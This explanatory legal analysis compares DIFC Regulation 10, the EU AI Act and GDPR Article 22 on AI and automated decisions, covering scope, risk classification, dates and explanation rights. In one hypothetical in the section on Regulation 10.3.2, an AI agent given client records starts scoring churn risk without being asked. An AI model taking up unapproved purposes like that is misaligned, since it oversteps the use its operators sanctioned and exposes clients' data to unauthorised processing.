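# DIFC Regulation 10 compared with the EU AI Act and GDPR Article 22

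## What the three laws regulate, and whether Regulation 10 came first in the Middle East

Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre's data protection rules governs artificial intelligence and other autonomous systems when they process personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It took effect on 1 September 2023. Its nearest European counterparts are the EU AI Act, a general law on AI systems that entered into force in 2024, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to some decisions made solely by machines.

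The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a financial free zone, a district of banks, funds and fintech companies with its own civil and commercial law, courts and Commissioner of Data Protection. The federal criminal law of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) applies there, but federal civil and commercial laws mostly do not. Regulation 10 is therefore a DIFC law, not a law of Dubai or the UAE as a whole. It normally does not apply to a company elsewhere in Dubai that has no staff or servers in the district.

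### Three kinds of law

Regulation 10 is secondary legislation under DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2020), which the Ruler of Dubai enacted and which came into force on 1 July 2020. The law provides the basic concepts, the regulator and the sanctions, and Regulation 10 adds duties for one class of technology.

The parent statute is largely European in design. It divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who process it for them. Its six lawful grounds for processing, which range from consent to legitimate interests, are the same as the GDPR's, except that DIFC bodies replace public authorities. Its Article 38 has the same title as GDPR Article 22. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces the concepts in Regulation 10 to OECD guidelines and to UK and EU data protection law.

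Because Regulation 10 is made under the statute, a firm that satisfies it must still satisfy the rest of the statute. Regulation 10 expressly applies the statute's general principles whenever personal data goes into a system or its training. It does not apply where there is no personal data, so a DIFC fund can run a model that forecasts oil prices from tanker movements without having to comply with it.

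The AI Act would still apply to that model if the fund brought it to Europe, though probably lightly. The Act is a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by use, bans a few, and requires the makers of riskier ones to show before sale that their systems meet technical requirements, much as EU law does for lifts or medical devices. It can apply whether or not a system handles personal data. The act that amended it in July 2026 is based on the EU's power to legislate for the internal market and also amends the EU's aviation safety and machinery regulations, which suggests that the AI Act belongs with laws of that kind.

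The AI Act does address personal data in some places. For example, it provides a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The July 2026 amendments extended this basis from the makers of high-risk systems to a wider group that includes the businesses using them. It works as an exception within data protection law, and the GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act.

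GDPR Article 22 is much narrower than Regulation 10 or the EU AI Act. It covers one kind of decision, in a law that is otherwise about personal data in general. It doesn't need a definition of AI and doesn't have one, since even a spreadsheet formula that rejects loan applicants can trigger it.

### What sets each law in motion

DIFC (2023) defines a "System" as "any machine-based system operating in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner" that can process personal data and generate output from it. Humans, the system itself, or both may set the purposes of the processing. According to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023), this wording comes from OECD guidelines and the EU AI Act, which was still a bill at the time.

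The AI Act's definition is similar but adds a requirement that an AI system infer from its input how to generate its output. Under the Act's recitals, this excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Regulation 10 has no such requirement. A fixed scoring script that runs overnight and flags customers for review seems to meet the DIFC definition, if "semi-autonomous" has its ordinary meaning, but may well fall outside the European one. Regulation 10 therefore covers a broader range of technology than the AI Act but a narrower subject matter, so summaries that call it "Dubai's AI Act" misdescribe its scope.

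Unlike Regulation 10 and the EU AI Act, Article 22 applies to an event, namely a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A system that makes recommendations to a human who genuinely decides can therefore be a System under Regulation 10 and an AI system under the EU AI Act without triggering Article 22.

### Territorial reach

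Regulation 10 borrows its territorial reach from its parent. In the statute's March 2022 consolidation, Article 6 covers two groups. The first is any controller or processor incorporated in the DIFC, wherever the processing happens. The second is any other controller or processor that processes personal data in the DIFC under stable arrangements and more than occasionally, but only for what it does there. Processing happens "in the DIFC" when the equipment or the staff are physically in the district. (DIFC amended the statute again in 2025, so a firm near the edge of this test should read the current version.)

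The first group may become more important. *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* (Jain, 2026) reports a new federal decree-law that lets firms in the country's financial centres serve customers on the mainland. Because the DIFC statute applies to a DIFC firm wherever its customers are, Regulation 10 should still apply when the firm uses AI on those new customers.

Like the DIFC statute, the GDPR covers processing in the context of a local establishment, in its case one in the EU. It also applies to companies with no European presence if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The DIFC statute, at least in the 2022 version, has no equivalent rule for foreign companies that merely target people in the district.

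The AI Act applies even more widely. It covers anyone, wherever they are based, who places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there, and businesses in the EU that use one. It also covers makers and users outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU.

Suppose a wealth manager incorporated in the DIFC decides on loans using a scoring tool from a vendor in Paris. Regulation 10 applies to everyone the firm scores, wherever they live. If the firm also markets loans to residents of France, the GDPR applies to those applicants, and Article 22 covers any refusal the tool issues without human involvement. The AI Act probably covers the firm too, because using a score to decide a loan in France appears to count as using the tool's output in the EU. All three laws can apply to a single refusal, and complying with one is not a defence under the others.

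### The same words for different people

The DIFC and EU texts use the same three job titles but define each one differently.

| Term | Regulation 10 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The person under whose authority or direction, or for whose benefit, a System runs, or who receives the benefit of its operation or output | A person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity |
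| Operator | A Provider that runs or supervises a System for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction | An umbrella term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors |
| Provider | A person that develops a System, or has one developed, in order to make it available to Operators or Deployers | A person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name |

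"Deployer" is the most misleading of these terms. A deployer has to use the system under the EU AI Act, but under Regulation 10 it is enough to benefit from the output, whether or not the person runs, supervises or hosts the System or sets any of the purposes of the processing. Suppose a bank scores a portfolio of borrowers and passes the scores to a fund that is thinking of buying the loans. The fund has a good argument that it is not a deployer under the AI Act, because it never used the model, but it almost certainly is one under Regulation 10.

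Regulation 10 treats every Deployer as a controller, or as a joint controller where several share the role, and every Operator as a processor. Ordinary data protection law instead defines the controller as the party that determines purposes and means. Clyde & Co explain that with an autonomous system it may be impossible to establish who controls the personal data, so the drafters assigned responsibility to whoever authorises the system or gains from it. A firm therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the vendor's model chose its own purposes. However, the definition of Deployer has no clear outer limit. Read literally, it includes a customer whose loan the System approved, because that customer has received the benefit of its output. The statute's exemption for purely personal activity presumably covers that customer, but it would not cover a small company that applied for the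 same loan.

The definition of "Operator", by contrast, is too narrow. Clyde & Co describe Operators as technical service providers that develop Systems for a Deployer, but the text requires an Operator to be a Provider that also runs or supervises a System. The wording therefore excludes an outsourcing firm that runs another company's software for a bank but has never developed or commissioned a System to offer to others. Such a firm would usually still be a processor under the statute's general rules, so the gap matters less.

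The bigger difference is who has to comply. The AI Act places most of its requirements for high-risk systems on the provider, before the system reaches users. Regulation 10 places its notice and evidence duties on Deployers and Operators. A Provider that only sells software is affected mainly by a general ban on offering non-compliant Systems for commercial use. Article 22 binds the controller and does not mention the software's maker.

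### Dates and present status

DIFC proposed the amendments containing Regulation 10 in April 2023 and consulted on them for 30 days, according to Gokulan in *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*. The amendments took effect on 1 September and DIFC announced them on 7 September, so most firms heard of the rules after they became binding.

Regulation 10 has no transition clause, so its duties date from 2023. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, last reviewed in December 2024, recorded no enforcement activity on AI up to then. The Tunisian website Noqta dates full enforcement to 1 January 2026. That date does not appear in the regulation and is best understood as the start of active enforcement.

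Regulation 10 may soon change. DIFC consulted on amendments from 18 June to 18 July 2026 (Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026). Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* describes proposals that mostly concern Regulation 10 and would add a Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification. DIFC's release, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), lists clearer certification duties, a clearer role for the Autonomous Systems Officer (the compliance officer that Regulation 10 requires for certain high-risk uses) and new powers for the Commissioner to recognise certification schemes. News coverage up to late November 2026 contains no announcement that DIFC has enacted any of these changes. The 2023 text is therefore the one to work from, unless DIFC's online legal database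 shows a newer version.

The changes to European law come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplification proposals that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. Its AI and data proposals have progressed very differently.

The AI strand is law. Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems would have begun to apply. The recitals put the delay down to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act now gives these dates:

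- 2 February 2025: the general provisions and the original list of prohibited practices.
- 2 August 2025: the rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties.
- 2 August 2026: everything without a date of its own.
- 2 December 2026: two new prohibitions, aimed at systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the main requirements for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

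The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, from August 2027 to August 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. A separate grace period has just run out. Generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's transparency duties for synthetic content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support a sufficient level of AI literacy, rather than ensure it.

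The data strand, still a proposal, would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to recast Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a statement of when such decisions are allowed. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, examined a Council draft from the spring and found that the changes to Article 22's structure appeared to have been dropped. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, which may differ from the draft EDRi saw. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explained the next day that negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament settles its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks paused after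 a split inside Parliament's largest group. Article 22 therefore still has its original 2016 wording, which has applied since 25 May 2018.

At the end of 2026, the central requirements of the AI Act, the best-known of the three laws, do not yet apply. A DIFC firm that scores borrowers with AI already has duties under Regulation 10. A similar firm in Frankfurt is already bound by the GDPR, but the AI Act's high-risk chapter will not apply to it for another year.

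### The claim to be first

In a September 2023 release, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *DIFC Enacts Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), DIFC called Regulation 10 the first enacted regulations in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia "on the processing of personal data via autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". Law firms reworded this claim. Baker McKenzie called it the first of its kind in the Gulf to impose specific obligations on controllers and processors that use such systems. Clyde & Co wrote only that it was one of the first pieces of legislation regulating AI in the Middle East. None of the three called it "the first AI regulation in the Middle East", which is the version readers are most likely to remember and the hardest to defend.

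Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023, on autonomous vehicles, is a binding law that predates Regulation 10 and regulates machines that depend on AI to drive. It dates from April 2023 and took effect 90 days after publication. It is a counterexample to the broad claim that Regulation 10 was the Middle East's first binding AI regulation. But it covers licensing and road safety, so it doesn't contradict DIFC's narrower wording.

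Several other candidates don't count because they were never enacted as law. In 2021 four UAE financial regulators, including the DIFC's own, issued guidelines for financial institutions on "enabling technologies", including AI. Regulation 10 names these guidelines as a standard that a firm may cite in its notices, but they are only guidance. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority put voluntary ethics principles out for consultation in 2022 and published the first final version in September 2023. Israel's government published a draft AI policy in late 2022 and the final one in December 2023, which recommended soft, sector-by-sector regulation over a general AI law.

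Data protection statutes are stronger counterexamples to the claim that Regulation 10 came first, because they are binding and cover personal data. Bahrain's 2018 law, in force since August 2019, lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing. The DIFC's own Article 38 has covered such decisions since July 2020, and both Abu Dhabi's financial free zone and the UAE's federal data protection law followed in 2021. DIFC's claim also extends to Africa, where Kenya's 2019 act and South Africa's data protection law have sections on automated decisions. Taken at face value, "processing of personal data via autonomous systems" surely includes solely automated decisions about people, and on that reading Regulation 10 was not the first such rule even in the DIFC.

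The claim holds if "on" means that the system is the subject of the rules. The earlier statutes regulate a type of decision, whatever technology produces it. Regulation 10 defines a class of machine, assigns roles around it, and sets requirements for its design and use, even if it never makes a decision alone. None of the other candidates above did that in binding form, across all sectors, before September 2023. So the claim seems right for binding, cross-sector rules specifically on AI-type systems that process personal data, and wrong for AI regulation in general or for rules on automated decisions. Even the narrow version is open to some doubt, because it depends on none of dozens of jurisdictions having acted earlier, and DIFC's release offered no survey of them. Baker McKenzie limits the claim to the Gulf, which makes it easier to check and safer to repeat.

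## How each law sorts uses of AI by risk

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Regulation 10 has two levels and places a system in the upper one based on the risk its processing creates for the people whose data it uses. The GDPR has no categories of AI, but it requires more care when any kind of processing is likely to be risky. All three treat credit scoring as serious, but they differ on fraud detection and on software that reads employees' emotions.

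### The AI Act's categories

Lawyers usually draw the AI Act as a pyramid with four tiers. The top tier is Article 5, which bans certain practices, including building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5 also contains the two new prohibitions on sexual imagery.

The next category is high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. Second, Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement,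 migration, and justice and democratic processes. Financial firms will mostly be concerned with Annex III.

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human's assessment. The provider has to document that judgement. An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, reliability or behaviour, is always high-risk. A provider could therefore use the exception for software that converts CVs into a standard format, but not for software that ranks the candidates.

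Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and businesses must disclose deepfakes. Diagrams of the pyramid show these duties as a separate tier, which is a little misleading because they can apply on top of the high-risk requirements. A chatbot that screens job applicants, for example, is subject to both. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, carry no duties tied to their use, only the general duty on staff AI literacy.

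The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots, in a separate chapter, whose duties apply however the model is later used. Providers must publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a general-purpose model, this chapter applies to the model's provider, while the tool is high-risk because of its use.

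### Regulation 10's two levels

Regulation 10 does not list banned or high-risk uses. DIFC explained why in its consultation paper, *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (April 2023). It noted that some other jurisdictions were trying to regulate the content of algorithms. DIFC regarded generative systems as still largely unknown, but the ways to control how firms process data as familiar. It therefore proposed to start from data protection principles and add guidance and case studies over time.

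The lower level covers every System in a product or service that may affect people, for better or worse. Regulation 10.3.1 requires its design to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. Some of these requirements are clear, such as transparency, which means that the firm can explain the System's processing in non-technical terms, with evidence. Others are harder to apply, such as the ethical requirement, which calls for algorithmic decisions to be "unbiased and mitigated" without specifying what a firm must mitigate.

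The 2026 proposals would add "safety" to the five concepts. According to Hadef & Partners, firms would be expected to identify how a System uses data, assess the risks of harm, including physical harm, and reduce the potential for biased outcomes. The proposals would also add "physical" to the list of harms under security, which suggests that DIFC has robots and voice-controlled devices in mind as well as software.

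According to a guidance note printed with the regulation in DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), the definition of a System is not meant to capture purely automated tools that have no autonomy and follow fixed human instructions. This probably excludes the overnight scoring script that the definition alone appears to cover, and brings Regulation 10 closer to the AI Act on this point.

The more unusual rule at the lower level is Regulation 10.3.2, which forbids the commercial use of a System unless it can process personal data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, or that the System has set for itself strictly on the basis of human-defined principles and within human-defined limits. For example, a wealth manager might give an AI agent access to client records so that it can answer queries. The agent finds that it can use the same records to predict which clients are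 about to leave, and starts scoring clients on that risk without being asked. The scoring is lawful under 10.3.2 only if a human approved that purpose or the firm's principles and limits already allowed the agent to set it.

The guidance notes go further, calling for an exhaustive set of detailed principles "hard coded" into the System so that it cannot change them. It is hard to see how an agent built on a language model could meet this literally, since its instructions are usually ordinary text that the model interprets. But the hard-coding requirement appears only in the notes, and under DIFC's statute guidance, unlike regulations, is not binding. A firm with clear written limits and good technical controls therefore has a reasonable case that it complies. It would still have to satisfy Article 9 of the statute, which requires firms to determine their purposes when they collect the data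 and to keep later processing compatible with those purposes.

The AI Act has no direct counterpart to this rule. Under the Act, systems are classified and tested according to their "intended purpose", which the provider sets in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Humans must also be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. But the Act does not require a human to define or approve each purpose for which a system processes personal data, and its definition of AI expressly allows for systems with implicit objectives.

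The closest European equivalent is the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which binds the controller. Because an autonomous system may have no clear controller, the DIFC drafters made purpose limitation a condition that the system itself must meet.

At the upper level, Regulation 10.3.3 forbids firms to use or offer a System commercially for high-risk processing unless four conditions hold:

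- the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for such Systems;
- the System complies with all of them;
- it processes personal data solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes;
- the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

All of the conditions must be met. Mayer Brown's summary joins them with "or" and omits the condition that the System comply with the certification requirements, so a reader could wrongly conclude that appointing an officer is enough. Clyde & Co's summary states the conditions correctly.

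The condition on purposes is stricter than its lower-level equivalent because it doesn't let the System set its own purposes, even within limits. It also concerns what the System does, whereas 10.3.2 concerns what the System is capable of doing. A firm could therefore presumably use a flexible agent for high-risk work if a person approves every new purpose before the agent acts on it.

### Which processing is high-risk in the DIFC

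Regulation 10 takes its concept of high risk from the parent statute. In the March 2022 consolidation, processing is a High Risk Processing Activity if it meets any one of four tests:

- (a) New technology: it includes adopting new or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise.
- (b) Volume: it involves a considerable amount of personal data and is likely to result in a high risk to people, for instance because the data is sensitive.
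- (c) Evaluation: it involves a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, on which someone bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
- (d) Sensitive data: it involves a material amount of special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or criminal records.

Under the statute, a controller must assess the impact of processing in this category before starting it, and a firm that does such processing regularly must appoint a Data Protection Officer. Firms with fewer than fifty employees lose their exemption from record-keeping if they do such processing.

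Regulation 10.3.3 covers high-risk activities "set out the Defined Term, sub-clause (a)" of the statute's schedule. Read literally, this means only the new-technology test brings a System to the upper level. Many summaries omit this limit. Malik's *DIFC Regulation 10* (2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Vanta, sets out all four tests in the definition and gives credit scoring, employee monitoring and automated hiring as examples. Noqta adds insurance and fraud detection. These are sensible examples of risky processing, but none of them appears in Regulation 10. Clyde & Co, by contrast, describes the rule in terms of the new-technology test.

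On the narrow reading, a DIFC bank that has scored borrowers with the same machine-learning model since 2018 may not need certification or an Autonomous Systems Officer, because the model is no longer new. The lower level of Regulation 10 still applies. The scoring also clearly meets the evaluation test, so the statute still requires an impact assessment and probably a Data Protection Officer. A competitor that started using an identical model on similar customers today would have to meet all four conditions, because the technology would be new to that competitor.

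The readings overlap considerably because the new-technology test is broad. "New or different" most naturally means new to the firm, which covers a bank that replaces an old scorecard with a neural network. A technology can instead meet the test by making rights harder to exercise, as machine learning often does. For example, a firm that has trained a model on someone's data may be unable to erase that person's influence on the model without retraining it. The narrow reading would therefore still cover a large share of recent AI systems, and would mainly exclude older ones and those that leave people's rights and security much as they were.

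On the broad reading, meeting any one of the four tests is enough, however old the technology is. An insurer's long-established system for sorting medical claims would need certification simply because it processes health data. The guidance notes state that no System may carry out high-risk processing until the Commissioner has issued the certification requirements. On this reading, Regulation 10 therefore prohibited practically every AI credit-scoring system in commercial use in the district in September 2023. Sources disagree about how long that lasted. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* (undated) reports that DIFC has published a certification framework, but Mayer Brown was still expecting the requirements in January 2026.

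The wording favours the narrow reading. Where the drafters wanted the whole category, as in the record-keeping exemption, they used the defined term without citing a sub-clause, so the extra words in 10.3.3 should have some effect. But the phrase is missing a word ("set out the Defined Term"), so a drafting error is more plausible than usual.

DIFC's own statements support the broad reading. The guidance note on 10.3.3 refers to "any High Risk Processing Activities" and leaves out sub-clause (a). DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), written for an international association of privacy regulators, describes a certification process for high-risk activities as the statute defines them. Neither document settles the question, because the statute makes guidance non-binding and an award application has even less legal weight. The Commissioner can publish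 a list of high-risk processing, but a list would only clarify the statutory category, and 10.3.3 would still refer to one part of it. Amending the cross-reference would resolve the problem cleanly. Hadef & Partners' account of the 2026 proposals includes changes to 10.3.3, but they concern the Autonomous Systems Officer.

A firm planning its compliance should probably assume that all four tests count, since the regulator appears to think so and the new-technology test will often apply anyway. In court, the firm could still make a good argument from the text that they don't all count.

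### Impact assessments

Unlike the DIFC statute, the GDPR does not define high-risk processing (Latham & Watkins, 2020). Article 35 requires an impact assessment whenever processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technologies. It lists three cases that always qualify: systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-record data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The DIFC definition is evidently based on this article. Its evaluation test closely follows the first case, its sensitive-data test is similar to the second but requires a "material amount" of data rather than large-scale use, and it omits public monitoring.

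National authorities in the EU publish lists of other kinds of processing that need an assessment. In 2017, European regulators also adopted guidelines that list nine warning signs, such as innovative technology, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Processing that shows two of them will usually need an assessment.

The assessments are much alike. Both laws require the controller to describe the processing, analyse whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and planned safeguards. The DIFC assessment must also examine the lawful basis, including what happens if people withdraw their consent. If serious risks remain, the controller must consult the regulator. The DIFC Commissioner aims to respond within four weeks and can take four more, while an EU authority has eight weeks and can add six. Unlike the GDPR, DIFC law lets a controller start processing before the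 consultation ends if it has a pressing business need.

DIFC law requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and a modest use of familiar AI may meet none of the four tests for that category. Waystone goes further and treats an assessment as mandatory for AI because the technology is novel. Under Regulation 10, if an app or website uses a System to process personal data, the Deployer or Operator must also be able to show an affected person, on request, an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing. The GDPR does not require controllers to show their assessments to the people concerned.

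When the AI Act's high-risk chapter begins to apply, Article 27 will also require public bodies and some private firms, including those that score consumers' credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They can build on a GDPR assessment that covers the same issues.

### Four uses under the three laws

The table assumes that each tool has enough autonomy to count as a System and as AI, that it processes personal data, and that a financial firm uses it commercially. "Narrow" and "broad" refer to the two readings of Regulation 10.3.3.

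| Use | EU AI Act | Regulation 10 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit scoring | High-risk (Annex III, point 5(b)) | Broad: upper level. Narrow: upper level only if the new-technology test is met | Impact assessment required if lending decisions rest on the scores |
| Fraud detection on customers' payments | Not high-risk, because of an exception in point 5(b) | No exception. Broad: upper level if it leads to blocked accounts. Narrow: as for credit scoring | Impact assessment usually required |
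| Customer-service chatbot | Transparency duty (Article 50) | Lower level, unless one of the high-risk tests is met | Impact assessment only if the particular use is likely to be high-risk |
| Emotion recognition of employees | Banned (Article 5(1)(f)), except for medical or safety reasons | Not banned. Upper level on either reading, in most cases | Impact assessment required in practice, and a lawful basis is hard to find |

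Credit scoring is the easiest use to classify under the EU AI Act. Annex III lists it as high-risk, and a score is a form of profiling, so the provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). Malik describes the high-risk requirements as in force in mid-2026, but the July amendments had already postponed them. Until they apply, the GDPR's impact assessment is the main risk-based duty on a European lender. A DIFC lender must also carry out an assessment and may need certification.

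The EU AI Act's Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes AI systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". These systems profile customers constantly, but the profiling rule doesn't make them high-risk because it applies only to systems that Annex III already covers. A recital describes the exception more narrowly, as covering fraud detection that EU law provides for, although the operative text has no such restriction. The exception also applies only to the credit entry. The entry on life and health insurance has no equivalent, so an insurer that feeds a fraud score into the price of health cover can't rely on it. A bank that rejects applicants because their "fraud score" predicts missed payments is probably assessing creditworthiness rather than detecting fraud.

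Regulation 10 makes no exception for fraud detection. The DIFC statute recognises necessary and proportionate fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but that gives the firm a lawful basis for processing the data and does not affect the level of risk. An automated system that freezes accounts meets the evaluation test because a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to pay rent, which is surely a significant effect. The same system could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk chapter and still need certification in the DIFC.

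All three laws treat an ordinary customer-service chatbot lightly. The bank must make sure customers know what they are talking to, and in the DIFC the design and purpose rules also apply. But under the new-technology test, the chatbot moves to the upper level if the bank trains the model on customers' conversations and cannot later remove one person's data, because this makes the right to erasure harder to exercise. On the narrow reading, a new chatbot that answers questions about opening hours might therefore need certification, while an old model that decides who gets a mortgage does not. This is perhaps the best practical argument that the drafters did not intend the narrow reading.

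The laws differ most on emotion recognition. The AI Act bans it in the workplace, but only where the system infers emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices. The ban does not cover software that judges employees' mood from the text of their emails, though such software may still be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate performance. The ban also does not cover a camera that detects a driver's drowsiness, because the Act's recitals class fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

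In the DIFC, an employer can use the same face-reading software if it meets the four conditions. The technology is new to most workplaces and intrusive enough to increase the risk to employees' rights, so it should meet even the narrow test. It is also unclear whether monitoring one's own staff is "commercial use", but that phrase may qualify only "make available", the last verb in 10.3.3, in which case internal use is clearly covered. The fairness concept may also be an obstacle, because it is doubtful whether such software works equally well on people of different backgrounds. Even so, a DIFC firm could lawfully use a certified system with human-approved purposes on its staff in Dubai, though using it on its staff in Paris would be illegal.

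## Notices, explanations and challenges to automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Under GDPR Article 22, a firm may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, the firm also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

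Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which left some doubt about whether a firm could go ahead until somebody objected. The Court of Justice of the EU removed that doubt in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to court.

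The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency, SCHUFA, could say that it had made none, and the bank would generally lack the information to explain the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if no one invokes the right. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's statute on scoring provided one, which the German court seriously doubted.

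The judgment sets no threshold for strong reliance. A score that settles nearly every application qualifies, but a score that is one of six factors might not. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies inside a single firm. If a bank calculates its own score and an employee then decides, the bank already has the information an applicant would need, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker. The main question in that case is whether the employee genuinely decides.

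### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the kind of explanation that SCHUFA had refused to give. A mobile operator had denied a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company claimed trade secrecy and lost in court. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already disclosed enough, even though the information disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

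The Court held that the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For instance, a lender could explain that it would have approved the application if the applicant's monthly debt payments had been 300 euros lower.

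The expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more than this, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores covering a year. Most applicants would find the Court's version more useful, although they could not use it to check the model.

A firm cannot refuse an explanation merely by citing trade secrets. It must give the material it claims is secret to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

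### Article 38, the DIFC's version of Article 22

The DIFC's counterpart to GDPR Article 22 is Article 38 of its statute, not Regulation 10. In the March 2022 consolidation, Article 38 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or "other seriously impactful consequences". It has the same three exceptions as Article 22 and a similar rule on sensitive data. Regulation 10 refers to automated decisions only once, in a list of what a firm must record about its Systems.

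Article 38 and GDPR Article 22 differ most in the right they grant. Article 38 lets a person object to an automated decision and require a manual review, but it does not prohibit the decision. A DIFC lender can therefore let its model refuse applicants and review only the cases of those who object, whereas a lender in Frankfurt needs an exception under Article 22 before its model refuses anyone. The two lenders may operate similarly in practice, since the Frankfurt lender will probably rely on contract or consent and offer human intervention on request. But it must be able to justify the automation even if no applicant complains.

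The DIFC exceptions remove a person's right to object when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but a firm may use them only if manual review is available. Article 38 does not expressly let people state their view or contest the decision, although a review that ignored the person's account would be of little use.

The exception for decisions authorised by law is more generous to DIFC firms. The statute treats DIFC laws on fraud, money laundering, terrorism and tax evasion as authorisation if they require processing that has legal consequences for people. If a bank's system freezes a customer's account under such a law, the customer may have no right to a manual review under Article 38. The GDPR's recitals also mention fraud and tax evasion, but in SCHUFA the Court held that the authorising law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

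The DIFC statute is stricter on children. None of the exceptions applies to a minor, who therefore keeps the right to object. The GDPR addresses this only in a recital.

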